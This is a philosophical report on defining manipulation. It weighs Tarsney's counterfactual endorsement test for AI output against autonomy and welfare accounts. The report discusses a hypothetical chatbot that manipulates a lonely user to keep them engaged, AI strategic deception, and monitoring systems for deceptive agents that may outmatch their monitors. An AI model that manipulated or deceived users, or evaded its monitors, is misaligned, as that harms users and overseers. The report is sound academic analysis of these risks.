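# Defining manipulation: the counterfactual endorsement test, autonomy and welfare

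## What a definition of manipulation has to settle

Manipulation is a kind of influence on what people believe, feel or choose, and philosophers usually contrast it with both rational persuasion and coercion. Familiar examples are guilt trips and flattery before a request. The word comes from the Latin for "hand", and *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) dates the earliest English record of its psychological sense to 1828. Philosophers began to publish papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. Interest grew in the 2000s, when Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote about nudges, which are deliberate changes to how options are presented that steer choice without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. Online platforms and AI systems have since increased interest further.

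The definition matters in practice because manipulation seems to invalidate consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient who agrees to treatment under manipulation has not given valid consent. They agree much less on which influences count as manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026).

### Identification and evaluation

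Noggle's entry separates the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Cohen divides the subject the same way.

The questions are distinct, but an answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. Suppose a theorist defines manipulation as all influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. A candidate who wears a good suit to a job interview, Cohen's example, then counts as a manipulator, because she wears it to make an impression and it gives the interviewer hardly any reason to think well of her work. The theorist can still say that manipulation is sometimes or usually wrong. But if the theorist says that it is always wrong, then wearing the suit is wrong too, and so is giving a clerk a friendly smile. Almost nobody will accept that, so the theorist has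 to narrow the definition or weaken the moral claim.

Most philosophers stop short of calling manipulation absolutely wrong. A more common view is that it is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect but possibly justified overall by stronger considerations. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb acts wrongly even though he saves the city. On the pro tanto view, the lives he saves outweigh the wrong without cancelling it, so he still had a moral reason to use honest questioning instead if that would have revealed the location.

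A weaker view holds that manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it which some circumstances defeat completely. If the bomb defeats it, the interrogator has no moral reason to prefer honest questions. Marcia Baron has defended a view that roughly combines the two. On her view, the presumption lapses in some settings, and where it holds, manipulation is still only pro tanto wrong. Settings where it lapses might include a play that works on its audience's emotions or a feint in a football match.

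Some philosophers deny that manipulation is always even pro tanto wrong. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes a doctor who words a treatment's odds so that a severely depressed patient will make the choice that fits her own considered judgment. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her but denies that this is even pro tanto wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, since so much of it smooths over awkwardness between people. In a dispute about a particular case, then, showing that an act of influence was justified does not show that it was not manipulation.

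### Persuasion, coercion, deception

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving them reasons and evidence they can assess for themselves. For example, a friend might explain to a buyer why a certain car would suit the buyer's needs.

Coercion is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, ties coercion to the threat or use of force, but also applies the term to an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. He adds that coerced people do have alternatives, since they can pay the fine or go to jail. For the philosopher Allen Wood, coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative, while manipulation leaves the alternatives in place and makes them less attractive, according to *Manipulation*, Harrison's (2015) review of the volume that contains Wood's chapter. Coercion also tends to be blunt and open, because a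 threat can only influence people who notice it. Milder pressure generally doesn't count as coercion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion excludes wheedling and emotional manipulation by stipulation.

Deception, on the standard definition Sunstein gives, means intentionally causing other people to hold false beliefs. It is broader than lying. An airline that advertises a ticket at "just $199" and doesn't mention fees that bring the total to $299 deceives its customers without making a false statement. How deception relates to manipulation is disputed. A politician who uses gripping images to suggest that the country will end if her opponent wins seems to be manipulating voters and may also be deceiving them. But fear and guilt can also influence someone who believes nothing false.

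Contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, coercion and deception gives a rough idea of what it is but doesn't define it, because influencing someone with a good suit or a friendly smile also falls outside those three categories.

In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming most or all of a person's mind. Alfred Mele imagines a dean who wants a lecturer called Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash her. They give her a tireless scholar's drive and erase the values that held her back. Some philosophers use such stories to argue that nobody is free in a world where prior causes fix every choice, because living in it would be like living under such a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation and contrasts it with ordinary manipulation, which uses everyday means to influence a particular choice.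 The editors of the volume that Harrison reviewed left out the global cases, and suggested in their introduction that such cases look more like assault or invasion. Harrison objects that these cases could pose problems for several definitions of ordinary manipulation, because the victims might know what happened to them and endorse it, with no deception and no harm to their interests. Few writers have explored the connection. This report sets global manipulation aside because the accounts it compares concern the ordinary kind.

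In politics, "manipulation" often also refers to rearranging people's circumstances. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) calls this situational manipulation and distinguishes it from psychological manipulation. For example, a party can win more seats by redrawing electoral districts, without changing any voter's mind. This raises different problems from influencing how a person thinks and feels.

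### Why "wrongful influence" is a poor definition

Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would answer the identification and evaluation questions together. Philosophers call this kind of definition moralized. Wood, whose own example is the definition of murder as wrongful homicide, argued in 2014 that words like "manipulation" and "coercion" are more useful when their definitions don't include a moral judgment. He thinks moral argument should point to objective facts about a situation that give us good reasons to condemn or approve it, and that a word can't be used this way if its definition already includes the condemnation.

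Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, illustrate the problem with defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Someone asks what is morally wrong with social media, and a friend answers that social media can be manipulative. Ordinarily that reply is informative. But if "manipulative" just means "wrongfully influencing", the friend has said only that social media are wrong because they influence people wrongly, which doesn't explain why. The definition doesn't help identify manipulation either. Two doctors who disagree about whether it is wrong to word the odds in a certain way cannot use it to find out whether the wording is manipulative, because they would have to settle the moral question first.

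Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilfully manipulating him instead of having security drag him out. We might well applaud the politician. This example is weaker evidence against the moralized reading than the point about explanation, since a defender can reply that the politician did something pro tanto wrong but had good enough reason to do it. Jongepier and Klenk note that manipulation could be bad by definition and still sometimes be permissible.

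Sunstein, like Wood, defines manipulation before judging whether it is wrong. He says a manipulative act might be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health. Baron, by contrast, holds that any adequate account must explain why the word has negative connotations. These positions are closer than they look, because Wood's objection applies to definitions that include the moral judgment itself. A theorist can still define manipulation by a feature that people have independent reasons to dislike, such as deception. Such a definition helps explain the negative connotations without assuming them.

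### Six cases

Philosophers mostly test a definition by applying it to real or invented cases and checking whether the result matches the judgment people would reach on reflection. Jongepier and Klenk warn that the intuitions used in these tests may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western democracies, and that manipulation may have clear central examples but no set of conditions that every example meets. A single awkward case is therefore evidence against a definition but doesn't necessarily refute it. The six cases below are useful because each supports more than one judgment.

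In SURGERY, a surgeon who wants a patient to consent to an operation tells her that it has a 90% survival rate. The surgeon could have given the same information by saying that 10% of patients die, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival figure. The patient has heard nothing false, the surgeon may be right about what is best for her, and any honest surgeon has to state the number one way or the other. But having to choose a framing doesn't by itself excuse the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with a man on a packed subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but who could have avoided using the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Gorin describes a doctor who quotes the 10% death rate so that a ninety-year-old will turn down a treatment the doctor considers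 futile. This doctor uses the same statistic as the surgeon for the opposite purpose, which raises the question of how much the aim matters.

Nagging appears on ordinary lists of manipulative tactics, even though it isn't subtle. Suppose a teenager wants a new phone and asks for it at breakfast, in the car and again at bedtime until a parent gives in. The parent knows exactly what the teenager wants and how the teenager is trying to get it. Nobody has lied, and a tired parent can still say no. The puzzle is what nagging could have in common with the sly tactics on those lists.

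In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example LEAVING, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but now feels tempted to go back. The entry doesn't specify the tactic her friend Irving uses to stop her, but we can suppose that he plays on her emotions. He is supporting a decision Tonya reached on her own, and very probably acting for her good. Even so, it seems that it would have been better to help her some other way. It is also unclear whether he ought to defer to her earlier decision or her present doubts.

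In the ELECTION case, which Klenk (2024) describes in *Rethinking Manipulation* and credits to Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because those arguments win votes. Gorin's own article has a similar case, in which Candidate Green cares only about global warming. She asks pollsters which policies are popular, adopts those and argues for them persuasively, then uses her victory to push through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. ELECTION is harder because the politician has no hidden programme. Voters can check the reasons they are given, and those reasons do support the policies. If anything is wrong, it is the politician's indifference to whether the arguments are good, which a voter might never detect.

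SELECTION comes from Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows certain facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to doubt her position. She accepts that the facts are true but thinks he would be mistaken to draw that conclusion from them, so she keeps them to herself. Breakey builds the case from five conditions:

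- Anna is trying to persuade Bob of a thesis.
- She sincerely believes that the thesis is true and justified.
- She knows of accurate information that Bob might count as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves that information out, for fear that it would mislead him.
- Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Everything Anna says is true, and she is trying to lead Bob to what she takes to be the truth. Everyone who argues also has to choose what to include. Breakey allows that a speaker short of time may put her strongest points first, and that a listener should expect one-sidedness from a salesperson. Neither excuse applies to Anna. But if Anna is right about the facts she left out, Bob has lost only facts that would have misled him, though she may be wrong about them.

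In CHATBOT, a company trains an AI assistant to hold its users' attention, and the assistant keeps a lonely user talking by methods that nobody chose. Existing technology works somewhat like this. Sunstein describes a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on, and some users, many of them teenagers, seem to become addicted as a result. Klenk points to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations, which serve to keep people watching whether or not anyone intended that effect on a given viewer. If a person had deliberately chosen the assistant's methods, we might call them manipulation without hesitation. But CHATBOT has no counterpart to Anna or Irving, so it is hard to say who the manipulator would be. The user may also enjoy the company and say so, although the assistant may have partly caused the wish for more of it.

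Philosophers have tried to sort cases like these in four main ways. Christian Tarsney proposes a counterfactual endorsement test for AI-generated content, under which influence is manipulative if it leads a person away from the choice they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. These are imagined conditions for judgment that are better than real ones but short of perfect rationality. Other philosophers define manipulation by how the influence works, for instance by whether it is hidden, tricks the person or pressures them. On an autonomy account, influence is manipulative, or manipulation is wrong, because it interferes with a person's ability to govern their own beliefs and choices. On a welfare account, the standard for influence is whether it makes the person's life go better or worse.

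## The counterfactual endorsement test

The counterfactual endorsement test comes from *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024), a philosophy paper about the text that large language models produce. Tarsney wanted definitions that could guide law and engineering, and he was willing to stretch the ordinary words to get them. He offers two:

- A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question further from the beliefs she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
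- A statement is manipulative with regard to a choice if it tends to move what the addressee does further from what she would endorse doing under those conditions.

A "statement" can be of any length, from a single sentence to a long essay.

Neither definition requires anybody to say something false. True statements can also leave an audience with worse beliefs. One of Tarsney's examples is a politician who says that "some people" may have to pay higher taxes under a plan that will raise them for everyone. Another is a news channel that reports one crime after another by members of the same group, so that viewers come to think the group is unusually criminal.

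The definitions also don't require an intention. When a chatbot invents a slander about a real person, nobody meant to deceive. A campaign's staff may never read the personalised messages that a model sends to voters on their behalf. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions, and even if the models do, a particular system's intentions would be hard to establish. Tarsney's main reason for leaving intention out is practical. A system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises a similar problem for definitions that rely on an intention to trick, because AI may manipulate people in ways that nobody planned. Whether manipulation between people requires an intention is a separate dispute.

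### Semi-ideal conditions

A person is in semi-ideal conditions when she has seen all the available information relevant to the question or choice and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.

The person Tarsney imagines has seen the public records but may not believe them or draw the right conclusions from them. She may reason badly, and her time is limited. He chose this standard so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they think. Philosophers often imagine a judge who knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly, but nobody can observe what such a judge would choose, so a company that relied on that standard would be tempted to supply its own answer. Some philosophers doubt that even Tarsney's lower standard always gives a definite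 answer.

Only the addressee's own endorsement counts. Tarsney adds that she judges what is appropriate for her in her actual situation, which can differ from what she would do if fully informed. Suppose a woman is about to buy a house without a survey. A version of her who had read every document about the house would see no point in ordering a survey, but might well advise the actual buyer to order one. Tarsney takes this structure from "ideal advisor" theories in metaethics, which explain what a person ought to do by what an idealized version of her would advise.

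An objective standard would depend on whether the person ends up with true or well-supported beliefs and makes choices that are actually good. Tarsney rejects this because it would permit AI systems to mislead people for their own good. For instance, a system could hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get lazy people moving. He takes no position on paternalism in general, but he worries that in practice developers or regulators would decide which beliefs are rational and which aims are good.

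The subjective standard also has problems. Some people could read the whole public record on vaccines, think about it for a month and still come away with a false belief. The standard would count a true statement as deceptive if it moved such a person towards the truth. Because the standard considers only public information, it could also count an honest disclosure as deceptive. For example, a chatbot that truthfully reveals an insurer's unpublished record of refused claims may move a customer away from what she would conclude from the public record. Treating whatever the speaker truthfully discloses as available information could fix this, but the vaccine problem is harder to fix without again relying on someone to judge what is rational.

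### What "further away" means

The test compares a person's later beliefs or choices with a baseline. For choices, Tarsney's baseline is the option the addressee would take if the speaker did not intervene. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her take a different option, one she would regard from the semi-ideal point of view as worse for her actual circumstances.

The test can be more precise for beliefs because they come in degrees. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and would give it 0.8 under semi-ideal conditions. A statement is deceptive if it moves her probability further from 0.8, whether by lowering it or by raising it too far past 0.8. Tarsney suggests that a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, could handle more complicated questions.

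The choice of measure can change whether a chatbot counts as deceptive. If a chatbot takes this person from 0.5 to 0.99, the difference between her probability and 0.8 shrinks from 0.30 to 0.19, so by that measure the chatbot has not deceived her. Kullback–Leibler divergence from her semi-ideal probabilities to her actual ones penalises near-certainty heavily. It rises from about 0.19 to 0.43, so by this measure the chatbot has deceived her. The divergence is asymmetric, and in the opposite direction it falls from about 0.22 to 0.18. An evaluator would have to choose the measure before looking at the results.

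### A shopper choosing insurance

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two home insurance policies. Policy A covers floods, and policy B is cheaper but doesn't. Under semi-ideal conditions she would choose A with probability 0.8, and we can assume she would also endorse this for herself as she is. Before she talks to the insurance website's chatbot, the probability that she chooses A is 0.5, so the gap is 0.3.

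In one version of the chat, the bot dwells on B's low price and the probability of A falls to 0.3. The gap from 0.8 has grown to 0.5, so the chat was manipulative, even if every price the bot quoted was correct. In another version, the bot explains that B excludes floods, and the probability rises to 0.65. The gap has shrunk to 0.15, so the chat was not manipulative. This holds even though the probability is still below 0.8, and even if the website earns a larger commission on A.

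Tarsney's own rule for choices uses a ranking instead of a gap. If the shopper would rank A above B on informed reflection, then a push towards B is manipulative and a push towards A isn't. The two methods give the same result for both chats, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose she had started at 0.75 and the bot had moved her to 0.95. The gap would have grown from 0.05 to 0.15, even though the bot had pushed her towards the policy she would rank higher.

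Averages can also hide manipulation. If the same figures describe a hundred similar shoppers, the number choosing A rises from 50 to 65. The chat could have produced that rise by moving 25 people to A and ten from A to B. If those ten would have endorsed A, the chat led them away from their considered choice even though the total improved.

Now suppose that the single shopper moved to 0.65 because of a false statement. The bot told her that B's insurer refused half of all claims last year, when public figures show that it refused one in twenty. The bot deceived her, because her belief about refusals is now further from the one she would endorse, but it did not manipulate her, because her choice is now closer to the one she would endorse. A bot can also manipulate without deceiving, for example by reopening the chat window with B's price until the tired shopper clicks on B, even though she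 still believes that A is the better policy.

Tarsney wants to rule out benevolent lies, but his definition of manipulation allows some of them. If a lazy person would endorse exercising more, then a chatbot that exaggerates the benefits to get her to the gym is not manipulative by that definition. Only the deception test rules it out. Neither test rules out a chatbot that guilt-trips her into going while leaving her beliefs as accurate as before. The LEAVING case, in which Irving plays on Tonya's emotions to get her to stick to her own decision, may have the same structure. Autonomy accounts give grounds for objecting to it that Tarsney leaves out.

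Tarsney leaves them out deliberately. In 2021, Kenton and colleagues suggested that one way an AI system can manipulate a person is by bypassing their rational deliberation to get a response that benefits the system. Tarsney replies that a very trustworthy system might also bypass deliberation, because people take its advice without thinking it over. In his view, manipulation depends on whether people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

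### SURGERY, NAGGING and SELECTION

Tarsney wrote his definitions for AI systems, so applying them to people extends them. This is still useful because a chatbot could easily take the place of the surgeon, the teenager or Anna.

In SURGERY, whether the surgeon's 90% survival framing manipulates the patient depends on what she would endorse after seeing both the survival and mortality figures and thinking it over, not on the surgeon's motives. The framing manipulates her if it leads her to accept an operation she would endorse refusing, but not if she would endorse having it.

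Using silence as the baseline causes a problem here. Suppose, with invented figures, that the patient would accept the operation with probability 0.3 if the surgeon said nothing and 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. Hearing that 10% of patients die would raise the probability to 0.55, and hearing that 90% survive would raise it to 0.8. The survival framing leaves her closer to 0.6 than silence would, so by the gap measure it isn't manipulative. But the mortality framing is also true and would have left her closer still. Silence is a sensible baseline for an unwanted advertisement. A surgeon has to say something, though, so a better baseline may be the other things the surgeon could have said.

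NAGGING, the case of the teenager who wants a phone, shows an advantage of the test. The parent is fully aware of the teenager's influence, so any definition that requires hidden influence has difficulty with the case. Tarsney drops that requirement because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know how they are being influenced. Under the test, the teenager manipulates the parent if the nagging gets the parent to agree to something the parent would refuse on informed reflection.

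But the parent would be reflecting on their actual circumstances, which now include a teenager who will ask again at bedtime. A well-informed parent might endorse buying the phone to get a quiet evening. The nagging would then have changed which choice the parent endorses, so it wouldn't count as manipulation under the test. We could avoid this by asking what the parent would endorse in the circumstances that held before the nagging began. Tarsney doesn't say which version he intends. The same question would arise for an app that sends reminders until its user pays for a subscription.

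SELECTION mainly concerns belief, so the deception test applies. Suppose Bob gives Anna's view on abortion a probability of 0.5, and her arguments, which omit the facts about fetal development, raise it to 0.7. She has deceived him if he would settle at 0.4 after seeing everything, including the omitted facts, but not if he would settle at 0.8. Her opinion that the facts would mislead him doesn't change either result. Under an objective standard, she might not count as deceiving him if she is right about the facts, but Tarsney's standard relies on Bob's judgment instead. If Bob is also deciding how to vote in a referendum on abortion, the manipulation test applies to his vote in the same way.

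Leaving something out can count against Anna only in combination with what she says. If she had said nothing, Bob would have stayed at the baseline, and there would have been no statement to assess.

### Why AI should meet a stricter standard

The test condemns a good deal of ordinary salesmanship and politics. Tarsney accepts this for AI because he thinks that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than human speech. His argument has four premises:

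1. Existing norms tolerate mild deception and manipulation between people. A lawyer can profess confidence that the jury will acquit. A carmaker can advertise its safety award and leave out that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation.
2. The harm from this is manageable among people. We expect such talk and discount it, and speakers are not vastly cleverer than their listeners. It is much easier to cheat someone out of their life savings with outright lies than with carefully selected truths.
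3. AI weakens these protections. A model can write personalised messages to millions of people at once or pose as a crowd on social media, and future models may mislead very effectively without breaking ordinary standards of honesty. People may also come to trust AI assistants blindly. Tarsney says that he relies on navigation apps so heavily that one could easily route him past a particular billboard.
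4. Strict rules are easier to justify and enforce for AI. Tarsney takes this from Evans and colleagues (2021), who argue that AI systems might meet high standards more consistently than people do, that their freedom to lie may matter less, and that monitoring them could cost much less.

One objection is that rival persuaders will cancel each other out, as opposing advertisers often do. Tarsney replies that nothing guarantees this while the technology is advancing so fast, because one party could gain a significant advantage in an election just by getting a new system a few months before the other.

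Another objection is that the third premise exaggerates how persuasive AI can be. Tarsney's discussion of defences offers some evidence for this. Plato could not persuade the Syracusans to adopt his ideal state, and Einstein could not persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons, so great intelligence doesn't automatically bring great powers of persuasion. But *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites a growing body of research in which leading models persuade people substantially on political issues. The premise also doesn't depend on superhuman eloquence, since a moderately persuasive system that talks to millions of people who trust it could do a lot of harm.

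Other speakers also have reach and trust, however. A television network speaks to millions, although it can't hold a separate conversation with each viewer. Tarsney's premises seem to support stricter standards for any speaker with enough reach and trust. They give much less reason to worry about a single email that someone drafted with a chatbot.

Tarsney thinks that requiring AI systems to tell the truth would be useful but insufficient. Evans and colleagues propose that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a current system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Users could then ask a truthful system whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. But people can't question an advertisement, unwary users won't think to ask, and a capable system could discourage the right questions or answer them misleadingly without saying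 anything false.

Even if all four premises are true, they support a stricter standard, but not necessarily this one. A regulator who accepted them could instead ban particular tactics, such as false urgency.

### Defensive systems and extreme transparency

The most direct way to enforce the test would be for evaluators to record what people believe or choose before and after reading a model's output, and what they endorse in the best available approximation of semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Developers can also easily produce new variants by training the model further, and each variant might behave differently. A less laborious approximation is to reuse the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens study balanced materials, discuss them and question experts. Hewitt and colleagues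 built their benchmark this way.

Tarsney proposes automating most of the work with "defensive systems", AI systems that detect misleading statements by other AI systems and add context for the reader. A defensive system might add a note about the competitor's award to the carmaker's advertisement. Developers could train one by rewarding notes that move people towards the views they reach after sustained inquiry. They would need to collect evidence of those views only about once per generation of models. The systems could also look for patterns across many statements and flag a model or company that regularly misleads people.

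Extreme transparency would give readers and defensive systems more to work with. Tarsney proposes three requirements for AI-generated content, which a label with a QR code could satisfy:

- The content identifies the exact model variant that produced it.
- It carries a record of the prompt.
- It carries the full, unedited output on which the published text is based.

Voters could tell from the prompt whether a campaign had told its model to mislead them, and from the unedited output whether it had quoted a trustworthy model selectively. If they knew which variant of the model it used, they could distrust one with a bad record. These disclosures wouldn't help much when an innocent prompt to an untested model produces a misleading answer. In CHATBOT, for instance, the lonely user would find nothing incriminating in the prompt, because the assistant learned its methods in training.

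Enforcement is another weakness. Tarsney thinks it might be impossible to hide this much information in a few sentences of text, so he prefers that AI companies keep records of what their models write. That works only while a few companies control access to the dangerous models, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the label off.

Defensive systems can catch a misleading answer to an innocent prompt because they examine the answer. They work well against omissions and misleading hints, where a note can supply the fact the reader lacks, but are much less suited to nagging, where the reader already has all the facts. A note beneath a subscription app's fifth reminder might explain the tactic, but it wouldn't stop the reminders.

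How often people would act on the notes is also uncertain. Researchers have started to build similar tools, including the interface for exposing manipulative tactics in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). But according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), studies of protective interfaces have rarely checked whether they change chatbot users' decisions. Researchers evaluated one of the earlier tools by how much users learned, and others by how useful people found them. *AI Watchdog* also describes a more encouraging result from computer security, where interfaces that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

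Tarsney calls his approach of attaching notes to other people's speech "minimal paternalism". It bans nothing and answers misleading speech with more speech, but speakers lose some control over what accompanies their words, and listeners over which arguments they see. He thinks the speed of AI progress may justify this, provided that every AI-generated text carries notes and nobody trains the defensive systems to favour a political side. If a government made the notes compulsory, it would need very strong assurances of neutrality. Gathering the human feedback for training from a random sample of the population could help provide them.

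Tarsney also considers AI agents that pursue their own goals and may be more capable than the systems monitoring them. He argues that the defender has a natural advantage, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. Liars also have to keep their stories consistent, and most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. But he concedes that a dangerous agent might need to succeed only once or twice, so developers would have to detect deceptive agents before releasing them. The defender has no obvious natural advantage at that stage. He suggests creating one by telling the agent as little as possible about its monitor and testing it in thousands of simulated situations where deception would benefit it.

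### Honest mistakes

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that Tarsney's definition fails to separate deception from error. In one example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, and she convinces John that it is Tuesday when it is Monday. She has moved him away from what he would believe with the relevant information, so her statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, though most people would say that she made a mistake.

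In Thormann's AI example, a model has picked up from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks about it, the model repeats the claim and links to a forum post. The user now believes something false, but the answer matches the model's internal representation of the facts. Thormann says the definition also covers hallucinations, and flattery that a model produces only because training has penalised it for contradicting users.

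Thormann proposes a narrower category, strategic deception. A system deceives strategically if it causes a person to hold a false belief, internally represents that belief as false, and acts from something like a desire for the person to hold it and something like a belief that its behaviour will achieve this. These states can be much simpler than human beliefs and desires, and on Thormann's account even a thermostat has very limited ones. A system that tracks what its listeners believe can adapt its lies to them, which makes it more dangerous than one that only makes mistakes. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, takes an intermediate position. As Thormann describes it, Dung requires that the false beliefs serve the system's goals, but counts a system as having goals whenever that helps to explain or predict its behaviour.

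Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney set out to define deceptive statements, not deception itself. This weakens the objection considerably. A user who acts on a false answer is equally badly off whether the model was lying or mistaken, and the same corrective note would help in both cases. The difference matters more to a developer who suspects a model is hiding its aims, since a mistaken model won't adapt its answers to avoid detection. Tarsney doesn't keep entirely to his own definition, though. He says hallucination should be much easier to solve than deceptive or manipulative behaviour, but a convincing hallucination is itself deceptive on his account.

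Thormann discusses only deception, but the objection is at least as serious for manipulation. Suppose the insurance chatbot has an outdated price list, sets out its reasons openly and recommends policy B. The shopper checks the reasoning, finds it sound and buys B, although she would have endorsed A if she had seen the current prices. By Tarsney's definition, the chatbot manipulated her, even though it used what looks like rational persuasion. "Misleading", Tarsney's general term for deceptive and manipulative statements, describes this chat much better than "manipulative".

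Other recent work on AI avoids this result by defining manipulation by how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as influence that undermines a person's ability to deliberate and authorise her own decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Neither definition counts the honest mistake of the chatbot with the old price list as manipulation.

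## Whether there is a fact about what a person would endorse

Tarsney's test gives a result only if there is some choice the person would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Moral philosophers have argued for decades over a closely related assumption, because many of them define what is good for a person by what she would want if she knew more.

### Full-information and ideal-adviser theories

People often want things that would do them no good. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains gin, but it contains petrol. A theory on which whatever a person wants is good for him implies that the petrol is good for this man. Full-information theories avoid that result by asking what he would want if he knew the relevant facts. Henry Sidgwick proposed a version in 1874, and in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) lists Richard Brandt, John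 Rawls and Peter Railton among the many later defenders of this approach.

Brandt's 1979 version uses a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind, and the desires that survive count as rational. Brandt limited the facts to those accepted in the science of the day or supported by public evidence, which is very close to Tarsney's limit to publicly available information.

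In 1986 Railton proposed treating the informed person as an adviser to the actual one. For an actual person, A, he imagines A+, a version of A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, a man who feels ill and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help him and milk wouldn't, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Michael Smith later used the adviser model to explain what people have reason to do.

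Tarsney borrows the appeal to information and the idea that the informed person gives advice, but leaves out the complete knowledge and flawless reasoning. His test also requires less than Railton's theory. An evaluator only has to compare the option a person took with the one she would otherwise have taken, whereas Railton's adviser has to work out everything that is good for A.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. How much that matters depends on what the approach is for. The forum essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, considers Sobel's objections in connection with a proposal for giving AI systems good goals. It distinguishes theories that define a person's good, which need a plausible answer in every case, from methods of estimating it, which can sometimes fail. Tarsney offers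 a definition, but he wrote it for regulators and engineers, who can accept having no answer in some cases, as long as those aren't most of the cases they care about.

### The order of the evidence and the choice of idealization

The argument from order has four premises:

1. The test needs a single choice that the person would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
2. Those conditions require that she has seen the relevant information and had enough time, but they don't fix the order in which she sees it.
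3. For some people and some choices, different orders lead to different endorsements.
4. Nothing about the person makes one order the right one.

If all four are true, there is sometimes no fact about what a person would endorse, and the test then has no answer.

Suppose the patient in SURGERY reads two reports, one on the operation's benefits, which alone would count 4 points in favour, and one on its risks, which alone would count 4 points against. She gives full weight to whatever she reads first, then half weight to anything that conflicts with her leaning. If she starts with the benefits, she ends at 4 − 2 = 2 and endorses the operation. If she starts with the risks, she ends at −4 + 2 = −2 and endorses refusing it. Rereading doesn't change the result, because she still gives full weight to the report that supports her leaning and half weight to the other. Tarsney's conditions allow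 for this kind of bad reasoning.

Now suppose that she would have refused if the surgeon had said nothing, and that the 90% survival framing led her to accept. Whether the surgeon has led her toward or away from the choice she would endorse then depends on the order of reading.

The best reply is that a good procedure can remove many effects of this kind. Sobel's 2009 article compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first taste. An evaluator could likewise show the patient both reports side by side. Many choices also don't depend on order. It is hard to think of any order in which a pensioner could read the evidence about a fraudster and then endorse sending him her savings.

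Ice cream is an easy case, though, because trying one flavour doesn't change what a person likes. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that bigger choices do. In her example, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her article, someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Either choice will develop some of her sensibilities and stifle others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled personality left to base a preference on.

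Sobel made a similar argument in 1994, as crazy88 and the co-author explain it. He thinks the most plausible adviser would live each possible life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. Rosati's arguments also apply only to theories on which the adviser knows everything about the options, and not to theories on which the adviser knows what the person is capable of knowing. Tarsney's test is of the second kind, since its imagined person reads records and doesn't have to live anyone's life. But the public record on even a common operation is far too long for one patient to read, so anyone who tries to approximate semi-ideal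 conditions has to select and arrange the material, and the order problem returns.

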